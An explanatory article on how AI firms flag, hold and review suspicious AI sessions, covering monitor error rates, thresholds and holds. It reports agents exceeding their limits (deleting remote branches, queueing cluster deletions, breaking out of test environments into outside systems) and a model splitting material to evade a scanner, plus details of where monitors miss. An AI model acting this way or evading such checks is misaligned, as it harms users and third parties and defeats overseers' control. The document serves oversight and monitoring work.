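# How flagged AI sessions are held, reviewed and judged

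## What a flagged session is and what can happen to it

Companies that offer AI models use software to look for people who misuse the models and for models that do things nobody asked for. A flagged session is a conversation, or a run of an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, issuing commands and reading the results), that this software has marked as suspicious. The company may then ignore the flag, stop the agent, have an employee read the session, close the user's account or call the police.

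A flag is only a suspicion. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as output that a monitoring system has marked "as potentially harmful". The report also gives an idea of the scale, using figures published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on the agents that work inside the company. According to those figures, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Other software filters and summarises the flags before a person sees any, and people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts.

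### One session from start to finish

Anthropic keeps an internal log of occasions when its agents overstepped. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one entry, in which a user told Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Local branches are on the programmer's own computer, and remote branches are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

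A session is one continuous use of the system, from the user's request to the end of the agent's work. Its trajectory is the full sequence of messages, commands (or "tool calls") and results. Both are distinct from the agent's final answer, which can look good even after a bad run. This agent, for example, could have truthfully said that the old branches were gone. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists faulty reasoning, neglected tools and infinite loops among the failures that are visible in a trajectory but may not be in the final output.

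Claude Code has a setting called auto mode, which puts a monitor between the agent and the machine. A monitor is software, often itself a language model, that scores actions, messages or whole sessions for signs of harm. This one sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic strips out so that the agent cannot use them to get past the check. The monitor works in two passes. The first is fast and errs towards blocking. It outputs only yes or no, and a yes counts as a flag.

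While the decision is pending the delete command does not run, and that temporary stop is a hold. A hold can cover a single action, as here, or a session or a whole account. The second pass then goes over the same material with step-by-step reasoning. That is a small, automated form of review, the examination of a flagged session by a person or a model that ends in a decision. The request was vague and the deletion irreversible, so auto mode would block it. ("Would", because Anthropic's log lists the deletion among things its agents did, and the company uses the case to illustrate what auto mode is for.)

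The outcome of a review is called the disposition. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, release whatever the hold had stopped, warn the user, suspend or ban the account, or refer the case to an outside authority such as the police. Auto mode usually does something much milder than most of these. It blocks the command and tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, who can settle the matter with a short answer such as "just the local ones".

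Afterwards, a case record should remain, containing the preserved session, the flag, the reviewer's reasons and the disposition. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents for unsafe actions and needless refusals, gives a fair idea of what the record would contain before the reviewer adds a decision and reasons. When its automated judges disagree about a run, a human reviewer receives a packet with the user's request, the relevant rule, the agent's commands and their results, the state of the system before and after, and each judge's label and confidence. In the branch case, the before-and-after comparison would probably matter most, since it shows which branches the team lost.

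Real systems skip steps or change their order. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so the run is over before a person looks at it.

### Misuse and overreach

The branch-deleting agent overreached, meaning it went beyond what its user had authorised. Monitors also look for misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm. Because terms like "flag" and "review" apply to both, it is easy to forget that the user's role differs.

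In an invented example of possible misuse, a chatbot user describes violent scenes over several days. In them, a man with a grudge watches a building, picks a day and imagines how people inside will react. The user asks for help with the descriptions but never for instructions, and never mentions a novel or screenplay. A monitor flags the account, though the user may be writing fiction.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles flagged ChatGPT sessions. The company acknowledges that people discuss violence in "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous" ways, and that a pattern over a long conversation can look worrying even when no single message does. Trained staff read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, give it low priority,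 pass it on for closer review, or ban the user, who can appeal. If the company sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.

The user in this example is the suspect. Asking about their intentions would produce weak evidence, since a novelist and a would-be attacker would both say "it's a novel", and it might alert the attacker. In the branch case, the user is the likely victim, because their team could lose work, and also the best source of evidence, because only they know what "old branches" meant. Anthropic's monitor relies on this by treating the user's messages as evidence of authorisation and counting anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. That rule would be useless against misuse, where the user's wishes are the problem.

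The remedies differ for the same reason. Banning the programmer would punish the victim for the agent's error. Blocking one message from a person planning an attack leaves them free to rephrase it.

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- It is overeager: it understands the goal and takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find.
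- It makes an honest mistake about the consequences, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- It falls to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads.
- It is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

Anthropic tuned auto mode to the first two causes, either of which could explain the branch case. Its statement about misalignment now needs qualifying, because in August it attributed a set of break-ins by its models partly to "alignment failures", including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

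Some sessions are hard to classify as either misuse or overreach, because users sometimes ask for destructive things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Where people had approved the agent's actions by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

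A scale suits this better than a yes or no, since "clean up old branches" asks for some deletion. But it only identifies overreach. A session that scores high on both scales could involve a user wiping their own database or someone else's, and only the second is misuse.

Sometimes the victim of overreach is someone other than the user. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The people running those tests could say what they had authorised, but the victims were outsiders. Anthropic found the incidents by going back through transcripts.

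Users should also give more useful answers to a specific question about what they meant than to repeated requests to approve commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and suspects that many do so by reflex.

### Right and wrong flags

A monitor is right when it flags a harmful session or leaves a harmless one unflagged, and wrong when it flags a harmless session or misses a harmful one. The table shows these four outcomes for 1,000 hypothetical sessions, 20 of them harmful.

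| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 (correct flags) | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 (false alarms) | 931 (correctly left alone) | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of it:

- Base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Recall, the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- False-negative rate, the share of harmful sessions that it misses: 4 of 20, or 20%. Recall and this rate always add up to 100%.
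- False-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

People often confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 5% sounds as if 95% of the flags were right, yet here three flags in four are wrong. Both figures count the same 49 false alarms, once against 980 harmless sessions and once against 65 flags. The base rate connects them:

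precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the base rate falls from 20 harmful sessions in a thousand to 2, the same monitor's precision drops from 25% to about 3%. The monitor is no worse at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones, but there are fewer harmful sessions to flag and about as many harmless ones flagged by mistake.

Measured figures show the same effect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested detectors for "false success", where an agent reports a task as finished when it is not. With the detector set to flag the most suspicious 10% of trajectories on one benchmark, recall was 72% (95% confidence interval 63% to 80%) and precision was 50%. For every 1,000 trajectories, that is 100 flags, 50 of them correct. At 72% recall, there were about 69 false successes in total, so the base rate was near 7% and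 the false-positive rate was a little over 5%. The detector's false-positive rate is about the same as the invented monitor's, and its recall is slightly lower. Its flags are still twice as likely to be correct, because false successes are more than three times as common as the behavior the invented monitor looks for.

Serious incidents are far rarer than that. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million would have raised about 480 false alarms in that search.

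Anthropic's flag rate of one or two per thousand transcripts means that its false-positive rate is at most roughly 0.2%, because false alarms cannot outnumber flags. The flag rate alone does not determine precision or recall.

The table also depends on somebody knowing which 20 sessions are harmful. The user in the invented example could send the same messages, word for word, while writing a novel or planning an attack. The flag would be a false alarm in the first case and correct in the second. The table also covers only the monitor's decisions, but a reviewer can later dismiss a correct flag. Anthropic found that its staff had in some cases dismissed flags on flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer than they should have been.

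### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

Agents now work for long stretches without anyone watching each step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes actions that unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". After one such model behaved in unwanted ways, OpenAI paused internal access to it and began to monitor whole trajectories. On August 14 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. One customer, Nuro, leaves research agents running overnight. Pistillo and colleagues note that about 30,000 agents were at work inside Anthropic at any one time in August. If a false alarm halts an overnight run, a night's work can be lost, and if the monitor misses a harmful action, the agent can keep doing damage until morning.

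Flags have also become evidence in court. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) covers suits alleging that OpenAI flagged and reviewed the suspected attacker's account months before the shooting and did not tell the police. These plaintiffs say that the monitor worked but the company chose the wrong disposition. British Columbia later sued as well, and Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports 37 earlier US lawsuits over the same shooting. A separate suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges a false negative. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026), it claims that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" or that its designers never equipped it to recognise the threat.

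## When a monitor's score becomes a flag

Many monitors give each action or session a score, such as an estimated probability of harm. The monitor raises a flag when the score is at or above a set value, called the alert threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones. At a threshold of zero, the monitor flags everything, so it misses nothing and its false-positive rate is 100%.

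### The cost rule

The usual way to choose a threshold is to put a cost on each kind of error. A false alarm might take ten minutes of a reviewer's time, while a miss might lose a company its live database. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, set out the calculation. Call the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If a session has probability p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the session is harmless. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

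(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the rule:

flag when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. The monitor should then flag a session that is 98% likely to be harmless, because the remaining 2% chance of harm is above the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

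Elkan's example also shows why a single threshold may not suit every case. The bank loses $20 when it refuses a legitimate payment, because this annoys the customer, and gains $20 when it refuses a fraudulent one. It earns 2% of the amount when it approves a legitimate payment and loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent one. So the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. Similarly, an agent's command to delete a scratch file warrants a much higher threshold than one to delete a live database.

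The rule only works with a real probability, which a monitor's score may not be. For example, only half of the sessions that score 90% might be harmful. Ling and Sheng point out that a score can still be useful if it only ranks sessions correctly, because a company can test different thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one whose mistakes do the least total damage.

Scores are also too high when the training examples contain far more harm than live traffic does. Suppose developers train a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, but only 1 live session in 10,000 is harmful. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the score. A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 in the training mix, but odds of 99 to 9,999 in live traffic, which is a probability of about 1%. So if the threshold is a 1% probability of harm, this monitor should flag only sessions with a raw score of about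 99% or more.

### When reviewers cannot read every flag

The cost rule applies to each session separately, as if the company could always review one more. With a fixed number of reviewers, reading one session means not reading another. Suppose 10,000 sessions a week exceed the 1% threshold and the staff can read 500. If all the possible harms are equally bad, they should read the 500 with the highest probabilities of harm. If the lowest probability among those is 12%, the working threshold is 12%. The company is then acting as if a miss were about seven times as bad as a false alarm, even if it believes a miss is 99 times as bad.

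Anthropic's staff read only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that its internal monitors flag. The blog ai.rud.is (2026), which examines the company's August Risk Report, adds that the readers are researchers who work on controlling AI systems, and that a second stage of software chooses which transcripts they see. Whether a flagged transcript is read therefore depends mostly on the second stage's standard and much less on the first monitor's threshold.

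A company can also reduce the workload by scoring less of its traffic. According to the same blog, one of Anthropic's monitors checks 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of most of the rest. Another monitor, which reads only the model's output, covers all the extended-thinking responses from common agent software. Unlike a higher threshold, which drops the sessions that look least suspicious, sampling drops sessions at random, so a blatant case can go unnoticed because no monitor scored it.

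### Why most flags can be false

Harmful sessions are rare, and this limits what any threshold can achieve. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the classic source on this problem, which it describes for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting about ten records, so only about 20 in a million records come from a break-in.

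Suppose about 2 in every 100,000 records come from intrusions, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records. A third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, which still sounds good, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the difficulty of suppressing false alarms limits a detector's performance more than the difficulty of recognising intrusions does.

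Axelsson also considered how false alarms affect the person who has to read them. No experiments had tested this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson also cites a 1948 source for the advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

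The break-in rate in this argument and the rate of harmful actions in the table below are both assumptions. The error rates are those Anthropic published for Claude Code's auto mode, whose monitor flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones.

| Per million actions | If 1 in 10,000 is harmful | If 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 83 | 830 |
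| Misses | 17 | 170 |
| False flags | about 4,000 | about 4,000 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 17% |

At the lower base rate, only 2.4% of the monitor's flags would be correct even if it missed nothing. For half its flags to be correct at its present miss rate, it could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 12,000 harmless actions. It now wrongly flags 1 in 250.

Some evidence suggests that 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable order of magnitude. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model response, which is not quite the same unit as an action, and the figure excludes anything the monitoring missed.

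Researchers often test monitors at much higher base rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical behaviour before it happens, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. Even at that rate, no model had both good precision and a low miss rate. The 8% comes from the share of malicious queries among users, which the paper acknowledges is only a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) used language models to judge whether other models' answers concealed manipulative intentions, and GPT-4.1's precision collapsed when 5% of cases were positive. Both base rates are hundreds of times higher than 1 in 10,000, so a monitor with the same error rates would have far lower precision on live traffic.

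A monitor with 2% precision can still be worth using. If a false flag does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the 4,000 false flags and 17 misses in the table's middle column add up to about 5,700 units. Without a monitor, 100 misses would add up to 9,900. If each false flag did 3 units of harm instead of 1, the monitor would do more harm than good.

### Two stages in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic reached the 0.4% figure by checking suspicious actions twice. The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design, checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It skips file reads and searches because they cannot change anything, and edits to files inside the project because programmers can inspect them through version control.

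Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, along with the results of the agent's commands, because those results could include a file or web page with planted instructions. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the commands themselves. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Showing it only the commands led to fewer misses, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

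Removing the results loses information. For example, if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that job or invented it. By August 2026, Anthropic had restored some context, including whether a repository (a project's store of code) is public and whether it holds unsaved work that a command is about to discard.

Auto mode uses rules written in ordinary prose, according to Anthropic's documentation, and has no numerical threshold for users to adjust. Hard rules block an action whatever the user wants, while soft rules block it unless an exception applies or the user has asked for that exact action. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. Adding a soft rule makes the classifier stricter about only one kind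 of action, which a single numerical threshold could not do.

Auto mode has two passes, a fast filter followed by a reasoning stage. The fast filter is the closest thing to a low threshold. The two passes use the same prompt except for the final instruction, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first pass in the second.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

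| | Real tool calls (10,000): false positives | Real overeager actions (52): misses | Synthetic data theft (1,000): misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only what the fast filter has flagged. It can clear flags but can't raise them, so adding it could only increase misses or leave them unchanged. It cleared about 95% of the false flags, but also about 11% of the correct flags on the real overeager actions and 4% on the synthetic ones.

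This is a good trade under most assumptions because harmful actions are rare. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the fast filter alone would raise about 85,000 false flags per million actions. With a false flag weighted at 1 and a miss at 99, its errors would add up to almost nine times the total with no monitor. Anthropic would do better with the fast filter alone only if a miss were at least about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss could conceivably be that much worse if the action deletes a live database, particularly since a false alarm in auto mode usually only makes the agent retry.

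The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% false-positive rate. It comes from only 52 cases, 9 of which were missed, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The false-positive rate comes from about 40 wrong flags in 10,000 calls, so its interval is only about 0.3% to 0.5%. (The 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52. Anthropic does not explain it, though averaging over several runs would produce such a figure.) The uncertainty about misses hardly matters to someone reading the flags, because precision at the lower base rate stays near 2% at either end of the interval. It matters much more to someone relying on auto mode to protect a database, because auto mode could be missing anywhere from one dangerous action in eleven to nearly one in three.

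Later tests used more cases. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study, a miss rate of 11%. These commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 earlier cases depended on whether the user had authorised the action. In an outside stress test, the miss rate on deliberate attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The improvement is hard to judge because the August post gives no new false-positive rate, and a classifier can miss fewer dangerous actions by blocking more actions overall, without getting better at telling dangerous ones from safe ones.

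Two stages also make very large searches possible. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, a first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those 9.2 million, and the search found the four incidents that the company already knew about. No team of people could have read that many transcripts, but with a model as the second reader, Anthropic could keep the first threshold very low.

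People can also act as the second stage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes a tool that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started building before auto mode existed. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. That person would have to review up to 10% of actions, close to the 8.5% of harmless calls that auto mode's fast filter flags. The engineer dropped the project when auto mode came out.

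### Flags on actions and flags on whole sessions

Auto mode evaluates one action at a time, deciding whether to allow it before it runs. It also takes earlier messages and commands into account. For instance, if an agent writes a script and later runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script would do.

OpenAI found that checks on individual actions were not enough for a model that worked for long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to access other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then split up the material the scanner looked for so that no single piece would trigger it. Each step could look acceptable, even though nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI then added a trajectory monitor that can pause the session.

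The company describes its first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. It says this does not weaken the safeguards. That is possible if the monitor has become better at telling good trajectories from bad ones, but raising the threshold alone would let more bad ones through.

A monitor that scores a trajectory repeatedly needs a rule for turning those scores into one flag. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) tests a baseline system in which a language model reads the conversation after each turn and estimates the probability that the conversation will eventually fail. The system raises an alert at the first turn where the estimate reaches a threshold, and predicts success if no turn does. A lower threshold produces earlier alerts based on less evidence.

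Under this rule, longer sessions have more chances to set off a false alarm. The same is true if a company counts a session as flagged whenever auto mode blocks any action in it. If each harmless call has a 0.4% chance of a false flag, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 calls is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^100 ≈ 33%

The chance of at least one wrong flag is about 4% over 10 calls and about 87% over 500. To keep it at 5% over 100 calls, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 call in 2,000.

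Real calls are not independent. By default, auto mode trusts only the working directory and the current project's configured remote repositories, so it may block an agent each time it tries to reach a legitimate company server that nobody has listed. One missing entry can produce a string of false flags in one session. When false flags cluster like this, the same number of them falls in fewer sessions. With sessions of 100 calls and an average rate of 0.4%, the share of harmless sessions with a false flag could be well below 33%.

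Another approach is to set the threshold for whole sessions. A company could take many harmless sessions, note the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only 5% of them exceed. This allows for both length and clustering, as long as future sessions resemble the old ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested several methods for keeping false alarms over a whole sequence below a chosen limit. It used step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, with wrong solutions standing in for harmful sessions. Most of the methods designed to keep to the limit with high probability did so, although one exceeded it on a Mistral model at limits of 5% and 10%. Some of the more complicated methods caught more wrong solutions than the simple ones, but much later. If an agent could delete files in the meantime, the delay might cancel out the benefit.

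Rates for actions and sessions are easily mixed up, as a published figure from the payroll company Gusto shows. Vorwerck reports that, by the team's own analysis, roughly 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included at least one auto mode denial. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 33% above, which is the calculated probability of a false flag in a harmless session of 100 checked calls. Gusto's 10% is an observed share of all sessions, whatever their length, and it includes correct denials. If every denial were false and independent, a 10% rate would fit sessions with about 26 checked calls each or, equally well, longer sessions with a lower false-positive rate.

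A classifier that blocked actions at random could also produce the 10% figure, so the figure cannot show that this one is "doing real work" without slowing down legitimate tasks, although Vorwerck cites it as evidence of that. One Gusto engineer said that the blocks he saw made sense, which is better evidence, though it is only one person's experience.

Waiting for a second flag can make a weak signal more useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to alarms, because acting on every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Auto mode has a simple rule of this general kind, which stops the agent after three denials in a row. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, three given harmless calls would all be flagged about once in 16 million times if the errors were independent.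 A run of three therefore means either that the agent keeps trying to do something it should not, or that the false flags have a common cause, such as the unlisted server.

### Thresholds and flag rates published in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 documents give several flag rates but describe the monitors' strictness mostly in words. In the September system card covering Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic writes that it chose a "wider safety margin" for the model's cybersecurity classifiers because the model had become more capable, and that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. If a more capable model can do more damage, this choice fits the rule that the threshold should fall as the harm from a miss rises.

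Another flag rate comes from a review Anthropic ran after a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how an internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biology requests for contractors. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. That is roughly nine transcripts per million exchanges, out of about 133 million. Of the flagged transcripts, 757 came from the company's own teams.

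Anthropic's monitors for its own agents flag one or two transcripts per thousand, more than a hundred times the rate in the biology scan. These rates don't show how often the agents misbehave compared with the contractors. The biology scan covered one kind of harm and counted only what it rated high risk, while the agent monitors feed a second stage that discards most of their flags. The two rates also use different units, because one transcript can contain many exchanges.

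## What a hold stops and who can lift it

A hold is a temporary stop that lasts until a person or system decides what to do. For example, OpenAI's software scans all uploaded images and videos for child sexual abuse material, according to the company's 2024 description of its consumer services. When the software flags an image, OpenAI removes it temporarily and a human moderator looks at it. If the moderator finds it illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Otherwise, the company considers whether it breaks any other rule.

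No decision is pending after a refusal, a warning or a ban. A user whose request is refused can rephrase it at once. A warning doesn't stop anything, and OpenAI tells users that receiving one does not by itself mean they have lost their account. A ban is a decision already made, though an appeal may reopen it. Anthropic uses separate terms for bans and holds on its support page. It bans accounts for reasons such as repeated violations of its usage policy, but puts an organisation "on hold" because of unusual activity, and members can then ask Anthropic's staff to take another look.

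A suspension is a hold if a review will decide whether it continues, and a penalty if it runs for a fixed time regardless of what a review finds. An old OpenAI help article about an image generator, *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, describes holds. Software suspended users automatically, then staff reviewed each suspension and restored access if it had been unjustified.

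### How holds differ

Holds differ in what they stop, whether they act before or after the effect they are meant to prevent, how long they last and who may lift them.

| Hold | What stops | When it acts | How long it lasts | Who or what lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's check on a command | One action | Before the command runs | Until the classifier decides | The classifier |
| Auto mode after repeated denials | The session | Before any further risky action | Until the user responds | The user |
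| OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents | The session | After some actions have run | Until the user decides | The user |
| OpenAI's image check | One image | After the upload | Until a moderator decides | The moderator |
| ChatGPT's temporary suspension | The account | After the request | For a period given in an email | The end of the period, or OpenAI on appeal |
| OpenAI's internal pause in 2026 | A whole deployment | After several incidents | Until OpenAI had tested new safeguards | OpenAI |

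A narrow hold needs an accurate monitor to identify the right command to stop. A company can pause a whole deployment knowing only that the model sometimes misbehaves, but the pause also stops all the harmless sessions.

### Stopping an agent

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks a command, the agent receives a denial instead of the command's result, along with an instruction not to work around the block. Anthropic lets the agent keep running because even a 0.4% false-positive rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false alarm ended the session.

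The command is held only while the classifier decides, and a denial settles the case. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, a longer hold begins, and the user approves or denies the agent's commands from then on. Anthropic calls this a fallback to manual approvals in its August 2026 description.

Claude Code can also run in "headless" mode, which has no interface for asking a user. Auto mode then ends the process after the same number of denials that would cause a hold if a user were present. On a very long run, false alarms alone could reach the limit. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 false denials would take about 5,000 checked commands on average. An unlisted server could cause three in a row much sooner.

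Auto mode can block an agent from delegating part of its task to another agent. When the second agent returns its results, the classifier reviews that agent's actions, but a flag at that point only adds a warning to the results.

OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents checks the trajectory for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit set by the user or a safety boundary. When the monitor finds them, it pauses the whole session and alerts the user, who can review the session and let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions, information they need to make that decision. Anthropic's classifier for break-outs from test environments does not offer this choice, so a false alarm ends the run.

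Pausing an agent may not stop what it has already started. In a long session Anthropic describes, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of a shared computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If a monitor had paused the agent after the cluster accepted the deletions, the cluster could still have carried them out.

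### Stopping a person

In November 2026, OpenAI announced new measures in ChatGPT against people who ask for child sexual abuse material. According to Business Today, which cites the company's help centre, ChatGPT displays a warning and does not let the user continue the conversation. If the user was signed in, it hides the chat from their history, and they can't reopen it. In some cases OpenAI also suspends the account and signs the user out. Neither acknowledging the warning nor filing an appeal restores access. The user can sign in again when the suspension ends, unless another restriction applies.

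Press accounts differ on how long the suspension lasts. Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a 24-hour pause, and Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* gives the same figure. Business Today reports that OpenAI has not specified a standard 24-hour period and tells each user the length by email. OpenAI's general help page on suspensions also gives no fixed length and refers users to their notification. The usual length for a first violation is probably 24 hours, but OpenAI has not committed to that in its help pages.

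The accounts also differ on what happens to the chat. Kumari writes that ChatGPT removes it. Infobae first writes that ChatGPT deletes it, then cites the help page for the narrower claim that it disappears from the user's history. This matters on appeal because a reviewer can read the chat only if it was hidden rather than deleted.

The hidden chat is not on hold by the strict definition, because OpenAI describes no later decision that would restore it. The suspension is closer to a penalty with an end date, although a successful appeal could presumably shorten it. The measures cover personal accounts on the web and mobile apps. They don't yet apply to business and education workspaces, voice mode, Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) or the desktop apps. People who use ChatGPT without signing in may see the warning, but they can't be suspended because they have no account.

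OpenAI is introducing a similar sequence for violence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If several chats end this way, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. As in auto mode, repeated stops can lead to a stop at a higher level. But the coding agent is told why it was stopped and can try something safer in the same session, while a novelist whose chat has ended has to start again.

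OpenAI may show GPT-5.6 users who ask about cybersecurity or biological research a message that the request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time. The user can wait or retry with a faster model that may handle complex requests less well. Whether this message appears depends on the request and the account's recent activity.

With an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the switch was automatic. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that field. Nothing waits for a decision, so this is not a hold. A wrongly flagged programmer still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Unless notified of the switch, the programmer could mistake that answer for the best the stronger model can do. OpenAI wrote that it was still refining its notifications.

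### Pausing a whole deployment

OpenAI built its session monitor after an internal model repeatedly acted outside its limits. In one evaluation, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model got past restrictions on outside access to follow those instructions. OpenAI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its existing tests, and it paused the model's internal deployment.

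OpenAI then turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and trained the model to do better. Finally, it added the session monitor and the tools that let users inspect a run. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

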